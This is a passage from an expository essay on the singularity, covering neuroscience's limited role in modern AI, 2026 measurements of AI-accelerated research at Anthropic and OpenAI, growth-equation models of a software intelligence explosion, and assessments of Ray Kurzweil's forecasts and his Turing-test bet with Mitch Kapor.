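| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but the two models with more reinforcement learning, o1 and o3, scored higher.

Neuroscience contributed some of the basic ideas in artificial intelligence. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simple artificial neuron in 1943 as a model of real neurons. Hubel and Wiesel's research on the visual cortex inspired Fukushima's pattern recognizer, which in turn inspired the image-recognition networks of 2012. Psychologists' work on how animals learn from rewards influenced reinforcement learning.

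Most of these ideas were decades old when the first capable language models were built. Backpropagation came from calculus and engineering. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer to improve machine translation, with a design that graphics chips could run efficiently. A unit in a transformer adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function, with no dendrites, spikes or neuromodulators. I. J. Good was right to expect vast artificial neural circuitry, but its builders did not need his theory of how groups of neurons work together, or a better theory, to make it.

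### Loeb's comparison with astronomy

Gerald Loeb, a professor of biomedical engineering at the University of Southern California, argues in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”* (2015) that we needn't fear the singularity because the brain is so complex. He compares artificial intelligence with space travel. While engineers progressed from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers discovered billions of galaxies, so the edge of the known universe receded much faster than the rockets advanced. Similarly, engineers can now pack as many transistors onto silicon as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have learned that each neuron does far more than a transistor. Loeb concludes that the singularity can be near only if the accelerating discoveries about the nervous system are about to stop.

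The objection that singularity proponents underestimate the brain is a good reason to distrust any date for an artificial human brain, but it gives little reassurance about machines that do not copy the brain. Gidon and colleagues' discovery of a new kind of spike in human dendrites did not make it harder to prove a theorem or design a chip. A machine has to beat human performance, and discoveries about neurons help to explain that performance without raising it.

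Loeb himself expects networks of "1950s style neurons" to make whole professions obsolete, just as the aeroplane made the ocean liner obsolete. If AI research is one of those professions, the intelligence explosion can begin without a machine that resembles a human mind. This lack of resemblance does not make the result safer. Good and Vinge feared machines that people could not control, and a mind unlike any brain might be harder to predict.

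### Capabilities in December 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest examples of what such machines can now do. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Alpöge had guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

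The network could not have copied this proof from its training data, because the proof did not yet exist. A network that starts by predicting human text can therefore produce work that humans had failed to produce for 167 years.

Such a network is still not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, because it does not surpass people at everything. The coding test FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI-written change. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

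Part of the difference is that a computer can check a proof in Lean automatically and with near certainty. Reinforcement learning works best with quick, reliable scores, which research projects seldom provide. For example, a new training method may look promising in a small experiment and fail in a large one weeks later.

### How much AI research does AI do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, complete real research assignments without help. Their estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

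OpenAI's researchers decide which tasks to give the agents, so some of the rise may reflect a change in the tasks. The agents also contribute more labour than ideas. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's two latest models. Some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas with the coding agent Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

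Anthropic similarly estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development and takes part in more than 90% (Infobae, *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code as before they had coding agents. According to The Decoder, the company itself thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that if the code's quality and wordiness had not changed, the increase would still imply that researchers more than doubled their output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

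### Whether progress has accelerated

Because more work does not necessarily mean faster progress, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining the results, including test scores of unreleased models. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

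The evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the investigators found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

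OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. iXBT reports that OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the same kind of index. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, although the periods overlap and the two indexes may not match exactly.

A similar acceleration has happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI did far less of the research then, so a new method can nearly double the pace without runaway feedback. METR acknowledges that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration.

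Anthropic's employees described a much larger effect on their own work. Those who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People tend to overrate such gains, but a twelvefold gain in part of the work is compatible with a twofold gain overall. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

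1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI does 55% of the work (p = 0.55) 12 times as fast as people (s = 12), the work as a whole goes 2.0 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 2.2, because people would still need as long as before for the other 45%. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same concern at OpenAI, where tasks that are hard to automate could hold up progress as they make up more of the researchers' workload.

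### The exponent an explosion needs

Runaway progress requires each improvement to raise the speed of progress again, so a single doubling is not enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that naively extrapolating METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The outcome depends heavily on that condition. Suppose that progress now runs at twice its historical speed, and that the speed doubles again after every two historical years' worth of progress. The next doubling takes about nine months, the one after that four and a half, and the curve reaches infinity after 17 months. But suppose instead that the same amount of progress only adds one to the speed, taking it from two to three to four times the historical rate. Anthropic would then make about four historical years' worth of progress in the same 17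 months. We cannot tell from a single measured doubling which pattern progress is following.

Economists describe the feedback with an equation of the form

dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of the software, measured by how much useful work it gets from given hardware, and R is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

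While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because better software does more research on the same hardware. The equation then becomes

dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation from the discussion of Kurzweil's law, with a = 1 + λ − β. It gives runaway growth if a is greater than 1, that is, if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this as a condition on the ratio r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. An explosion driven by software alone needs r to stay above 1.

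In the table, λ = 1 and growth starts at sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about that rate for recent gains in algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in computing power needed for a given result.

| r | Exponent a | Improvement after 1 year | Improvement after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | −1.1 | 2-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 4-fold | 30-fold |
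| 1 | 1 | 6-fold | 216-fold |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 8-fold | 790,000-fold |
| 2 | 1.5 | 92-fold | infinite after 13 months |

No real quantity becomes infinite, and software would reach physical limits long before some of these values. But an r of 0.8 implies a slowdown while an r of 1.2 implies an explosion, and existing data are barely enough to distinguish the two.

### Ideas that get harder to find

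Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured β in several industries. Their best-known result is that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they found that β was about 3.1. With λ = 1, that gives r = 0.32, the first row of the table.

The philosopher David Thorstad relies on this research in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that people who predict sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence need strong evidence for such an unusual claim, and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not supply it. Besides the growing effort needed to find new ideas, he expects bottlenecks, because the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed even when other parts improve. He also expects limits on hardware and energy. He points out that ability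 usually rises much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate as computing power has grown exponentially.

Thorstad is right that Good's argument does not establish the growth it needs. But the evidence from chips does not support his conclusion in the way it first seems to. An 18-fold rise in research effort is 4.2 doublings. During the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times:

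r ≈ 21 / 4.2 = 5

Ideas became much harder to find, but research effort still produced far more progress than an intelligence explosion requires. Moore's law did not lead to such an explosion because engineers, not chips, did the research. The number of engineers could grow only through hiring, far more slowly than the number of transistors.

The chess example depends on the choice of scale. A 400-point rating advantage means ten-to-one odds of winning, counting draws as half a win, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Language models show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that ten times as much training compute reduced the loss by only about 11%, but such small reductions accompanied the change from models that could barely write a paragraph to models that could write a working program.

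### Models of a software explosion

Estimates of r for AI research are close to 1, compared with about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole economy. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed the evidence on algorithmic progress and judged r somewhat more likely than not to be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and allowed for r to fall as software neared its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

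A shortage of computing power could prevent an intelligence explosion. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million highly capable programs sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Suppose that research effort is the product of labour and compute, each raised to the power of one half, and that only labour can grow. The exponent in the growth equation then becomes 1 + λ/2 − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, it falls from 1.2 to 0.7, which is too low for an explosion.

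Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace compute well in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter.

Kaplan writes that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and was far less capable. Better methods can therefore make models much more capable without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic found those better methods while its stock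 of chips was growing rapidly.

Some methods also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If companies stopped getting more chips, they would also stop getting the extra benefit, so past progress would be a misleading guide to future progress. Davidson thinks the effect is small because he guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time.

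The most recent estimate is Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which separates two kinds of improvement. AI can become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or it can do the tasks it already does with less compute. In this model, if chips and human labour are fixed, AI progress can accelerate and sustain itself only if capability and efficiency each improve fast enough on their own. Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is so close to the threshold that it could fall on either side. This acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, and AI companies hold the data that would reduce it.

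AI research is accelerating, at least at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that this is a runaway process. The measurements that could show it concern software, chips and research tasks, and none of them depends on how a neuron works.

### Energy

The brain is still remarkably economical. In thirty years, a brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on recent chips needs very roughly

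10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule) = 2.5 × 10¹⁴ joules ≈ 70 million kilowatt-hours

allowing for cooling and for the time that chips spend waiting for data. That is about 13,000 times as much.

However, a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows. Once it runs more than 13,000 copies, the training energy per copy is less than a human brain uses in thirty years. Running a model also takes less energy than many people suppose. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text request to Google's Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, which is less time than most people would need to write a full answer. An AI agent that works for hours uses far more energy than a single text request.

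Energy and the supply of chips limit how many artificial researchers a company can run. The energy limit does not prevent an intelligence explosion driven by software, because better software gets more research from the same electricity.

### Learning from few examples

People also learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on childlike amounts of data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, learned from 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many. The comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, because children also see, touch and act, and because evolution prepared their brains for language. Qwen3 also learned far more facts and languages than any child.

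A trained model can pick up some new tasks quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts the player in unfamiliar games without instructions. Humans could solve all of them, while the leading models scored below 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard version. The ARC Prize results he quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 70% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

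The need for examples slows machines most where examples are slow or expensive to produce. In mathematics and programming, a computer can generate millions of problems and check the answers. In biology, a single example may require an experiment that takes a month. AI research falls in between, because small training runs are cheap but a company can afford only a few of the largest.

### Learning on the job

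A brain keeps learning throughout its life. The connection strengths in most language models stay fixed after training, so a model that works on a project for a month retains only what is in its notes or its current input. Continuing the training does not by itself solve the problem. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. A standard network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, no better than a much simpler linear model, because the network had partly lost the ability to learn. The researchers prevented most of this loss by continually resetting a small number of little-used units, but nobody has shown that any method lets a large language model learn as steadily as a human colleague.

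This matters less for an intelligence explosion than it would for a single machine trying to improve itself. Companies replace their models every few months and can train each new one on what the previous one did. A new model and all its copies start with everything its makers put into the training data, whereas a human expert's successor needs twenty years of education.

The objection could still matter a great deal for the research tasks that agents do worst. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments, and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that people must put a lot of effort into correcting. Human researchers acquire that judgment largely through years of seeing their own projects fail. If models cannot learn it without doing the same, people will have to keep doing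 that part of the work, and its share of the total will limit how much research can speed up overall.

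## Expertise in neuroscience and the record of forecasts

Few readers can check claims about dendrites, brain scanners and growth equations for themselves, so most have to decide whom to believe. Kurzweil's critics often say that he deserves little belief because he is not a neuroscientist. Written out, the argument is:

1. Forecasts of the singularity depend on facts about the brain.
2. The people who make these forecasts have no training in neuroscience.
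3. People with no training in a subject make unreliable forecasts about it.
4. Forecasts of the singularity are therefore unreliable.

Forecasts about uploading minds, reverse engineering the brain or filling it with nanobots depend on facts about the brain. Forecasts about machines that do not copy the brain depend mostly on software and chips, so the relevant training for those is in computing.

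### When training matters

An outsider is more likely than a specialist to have missed something that everyone in the field knows, but this matters much less once somebody has examined the outsider's reasoning. Linden's point that a seven-micrometre robot cannot fit through a 60-nanometre gap would be equally valid if a non-specialist had made it. A critic who calls Kurzweil an outsider instead of finding a mistake is only making a personal attack.

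Kurzweil has made mistakes that a specialist would have caught. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. *Futurist predictions*, a study of long-range forecasts by the programmer Dan Luu, gives the real increase as about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. But Luu finds a similar fault in Kurzweil's forecasts about chips, which have nothing to do with neuroscience. Kurzweil extended the past trend without looking closely at what produced it. Semiconductor engineers at the time widely expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and undergraduates heard about this in class.

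The evidence on whether training improves forecasts is mixed. Luu found that the most accurate forecasters usually knew their subject deeply, as Microsoft's early leaders knew the computer industry. He admits that he picked these examples from memory, which could bias the result. Talking to experts does not seem to be enough. The physicist Michio Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists for his writing, and Luu rates his predictions 3% accurate. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts.

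These findings are compatible if accurate forecasting depends on feedback. An executive who misjudges next year's market soon finds out, but someone who makes a bad forecast about 2045 does not. Neuroscientists get feedback on their experiments but very little on their long-range forecasts. Markram knew far more about neurons than Kurzweil does, yet his timetable for simulating a human brain was even more optimistic.

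Outsiders are sometimes right when specialists are wrong. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no training in computing, argued that AI researchers were badly underestimating ordinary human thought. He was largely right about the methods of his day, though researchers with better credentials dismissed him. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism as one of its five case studies.

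### What the proponents trained in

Kurzweil's own field is pattern recognition. As a schoolboy he programmed a computer to compose piano music, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky later became his mentor. According to The New Republic, his best-known early work led to the flatbed scanner and the first reading machine for the blind. He also founded companies in speech recognition and music synthesis.

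Kurzweil has spent decades building pattern recognizers. This background is relevant to AI, but it may also explain his theory of the cortex, since it may well have inclined him to find pattern recognizers in the brain. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* quotes him as saying in 1991 that probably 80% to 90% of our brains are devoted to pattern recognition and acquiring skills.

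However, the claim that proponents lack training in neuroscience is false as a generalization. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 plan for brain emulation, has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm University. Demis Hassabis earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, where he studied memory and imagination, before co-founding DeepMind. Markram trained as a neuroscientist and did influential experiments on how the timing of spikes changes synapses. Terry Sejnowski, who accepted Kurzweil's figure of a million lines of code, is also a neuroscientist.

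This does not mean they support Kurzweil's whole forecast. Sejnowski agreed about the length of a program, which does not commit him to a date, and Hassabis has worked mainly on artificial intelligence, not on uploading minds. The generalization does fit Good and Vinge, who started the discussion and were both mathematicians.

The science writer Carl Zimmer (2010) asked neuroscientists about the singularity after attending a conference on it in New York. None of the researchers he visited took Kurzweil's extreme vision seriously. But Martha Farah, who directed a neuroscience centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thought some people were "way too quick to pooh-pooh the idea". The neuroscientist Randal Koene spoke at the conference in favour of uploading minds. Olaf Sporns, who maps the brain's connections, said of uploading that "This is not going to happen." He was much more hopeful that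 brain simulations would reveal general laws of thinking networks, which engineers could use to build machines with mental processes like ours. People trained in neuroscience therefore disagree about the singularity, though their training seems to make them more doubtful about uploading than about intelligent machines.

### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions for readers to judge him by results. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and scored 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

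Independent scorers have been much harsher. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group rated them through the website Youtopia. In 2020, 34 people rated 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

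| Scorer | Predictions for | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Luu found an even lower accuracy rate, 7%, when he checked a list of predictions on Wikipedia that a supporter had cited as proof of Kurzweil's 86% accuracy.

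Kurzweil's generous interpretations explain much of the difference. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct because people carry phones in their pockets and clip iPods to their sleeves. He counts cameras and music players as portable computers, so he says that most portable computers have no keyboard. He calls a prediction essentially correct if it came true only a few years late, because the book specified decades and not years.

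The volunteers may have erred in the other direction, since some probably did not know about recent products. They also disagreed with one another. In the 2019 exercise, individual ratings typically differed from a statement's average by about one point on the five-point scale. Some statements were obscure. A participant in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* quoted a sentence about employees' own learning and asked what Kurzweil was talking about.

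The score also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil once counted 108 predictions for 2009 and later counted 147, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* and his own essay. Armstrong extracted 172 from the same book. One was that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and the next was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the bold prediction false and the obvious one true, so a failed prediction about roads scored 50%.

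Kurzweil's high marks are not unusual for a forecaster who grades himself. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist calls Kurzweil's review essentially sound and says he found 66% of his own forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct. Armstrong thinks even 30% is well above chance for such specific predictions, and calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But nobody has worked out how well an informed person would have done in 1999, so the judgment that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster is partly guesswork.

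### Computing, AI and the brain

An overall percentage hides large differences between fields. The table uses some of Kurzweil's best-known forecasts, several of which Zimmer discusses.

| Field | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Wireless connections are commonplace | 2009 | Right |
| Computing | $4,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2019 | Wrong |
| AI | A computer is world chess champion | 1998 | Right, in 1997 |
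| AI | Telephones translate speech | 2009 | First popular apps that year, still limited |
| AI | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Computers have passed short versions |
| Medicine | New treatments greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease | 2009 | Wrong |
| Medicine | Life expectancy rises by more than a year each year | 2011 | Wrong |
| Brain | Scientists understand every region in detail | About 2025 | Wrong |

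Kurzweil's computing forecasts have usually been right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its timing. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares his target for that year with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and was more than a thousand times too slow. Graphics cards offered much more computing power for the money, but $4,000 worth would still have fallen well short of the target.

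Kurzweil's most accurate forecasts have been about AI. In a comment on Armstrong's results, one reader noted that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation came into everyday use a little later than he predicted, through methods that few people in 1999 would have expected to work so well.

Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain are his worst, except for those that were almost certain to come true. He predicted that by 2019 scientists would fully recognize that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own architecture. This prediction drew more "cannot decide" ratings than any other, perhaps because anatomists had known most of it for a century.

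This pattern supports the critics, because Kurzweil does best in the field he trained in and worst in the ones they say he misunderstands. But biology may also be harder to forecast. A drug trial takes years however fast computers improve, and neuroscientists have missed their own targets too. Whatever the reason, his dates for the brain warrant much more skepticism than his dates for AI.

### Sceptics who gave dates

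Many sceptics never give a date, which makes them hard to prove wrong. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the MIT debate, is an exception. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), he began an annual review of his dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, which run to 2050.

Allen and Greaves wrote in 2011 that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. Nobody can check that forecast until 2100. Their argument that the complexity brake would hold back AI as well as neuroscience has already held up poorly.

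IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked technologists and other thinkers when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil said they would match and then exceed people in all remaining areas by 2029. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a few decades was credible but stressed the uncertainty. Gary Marcus gave 20 to 50 years for machines that could read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. The economist Robin Hanson gave about a century if researchers managed to emulate brains, and two to four centuries otherwise. Brooks expected well over a hundred years.

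None of these deadlines has passed, but AI has moved much faster than the longer estimates implied. Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries looks far too long now that AI does a substantial part of the research at leading companies. Marcus's earliest date, 2037, may also prove too late. Brooks's forecast is harder to score because he changed the question to ask about machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and a machine could do every human job without anyone agreeing that it was conscious.

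Comparing the accuracy rates of optimists and sceptics can also mislead. The economist Bryan Caplan has a perfect record by Luu's count, mostly because he makes conservative predictions and bets against people who make bold ones. This is a good way to win bets, since most bold predictions fail in any given year, but it is a poor way to identify the few changes that matter most. Someone who always bets against human-level AI will be right every year until it arrives.

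### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, so a computer that got its knowledge from printed text would be missing too much.

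The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) are demanding. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must believe that it is human.
- After the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

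A session consists of at least three such trials. Even a perfect imitation would sometimes fail, because a person chosen at random might also rank below two of the others.

Computers have passed much easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each judge chat with a person and a computer at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike character, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, which also describes a repeat of the study with 15-minute conversations. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model took the test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for it. In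 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

Short conversations leave little time to find a machine's weaknesses. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that short tests do not show whether a machine stays coherent over a long exchange, and that a perfect imitation should win only half the time. By that logic, a score of 73% means judges had a mistaken idea of how people write. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Two hours with a determined judge would be much closer to the latter.

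Neither man appears to have conceded. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, does not appear to have held an official session, but it must hold a final one in 2029. In October 2025, the combined forecast on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) was an 85% chance that a computer would pass under the bet's rules. Models have improved a great deal since then.

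*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) summarizes Kurzweil's case as resting on reverse engineering the brain. If he wins his bet with Kapor, it will instead be because of language models, which learned from text, the method Kapor thought could not work. A win would therefore be evidence for Kurzweil's judgment about AI but very little evidence about his judgment of the brain.

### Surveys of neuroscientists and AI researchers

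Surveys are a better guide to expert opinion than the views of a few prominent critics. In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists on memory and brain emulation. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of the connections between neurons. The median respondent gave a roughly 40% chance that scientists could in theory extract some memories from the structure of a preserved brain, and about the same chance that they could build a working emulation from one.

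The neuroscientists' median dates for a successful emulation were around 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Kurzweil expects people to have merged with AI by 2045, when these neuroscientists expect the first emulated worm. This is the best evidence for the argument from expertise, since people with the relevant training disagree with him about dates. But they probably don't consider the idea nonsense, since they gave it a 40% chance. The respondents' level of expertise also made no significant difference to whether they thought memories could be extracted.

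AI researchers have generally expected human-level AI later than Kurzweil does, but their estimates have moved towards his. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2060. The combined forecast in a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which used a somewhat different definition, was also 2060. When they asked again in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers was 2047.

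In the 2023 survey, the researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. The forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer. These researchers know how AI systems work, but the 69-year difference suggests that most of them had no settled view of when AI would replace human workers. Many of the capabilities they were asked to forecast have since arrived.

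### The charge that the singularity is a religion

John Horgan, a science journalist, doubts that people believe in the singularity because of evidence. In a 2009 essay that Zimmer quotes, he called it "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". In a later post for Scientific American, he objected to a newspaper article that, in his view, treated the idea as credible because clever and successful people believe it. He answered that he knows clever, successful Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith does not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

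Kurzweil's forecasts do resemble religious hopes. He predicts an end to death, hopes to bring back his father, and has given a date for the singularity. The New Republic calls him the most prominent spokesman for "AI messianism". But a hope can resemble a religious one and still come true. People prayed for deliverance from plague for centuries before antibiotics could cure it. Horgan's point about clever believers is sound, but it also applies to clever sceptics, so it doesn't support the argument from expertise.

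Kurzweil rejects the charge. He wrote in 2005 that accepting the singularity is a matter of understanding, not faith, and he can point out that his forecasts have dates and so can be proved wrong. But his response when a date passes weakens this reply. According to Luu, by 2016, 15 years after making his life-expectancy forecast, Kurzweil had postponed it by 18 years, from about 2011 to 2029. Luu also complains more generally that Kurzweil keeps using the same method after it fails. However, Kurzweil has not moved the dates of his other forecasts, for 2029 and 2045, and the first of these no longer looks foolish.

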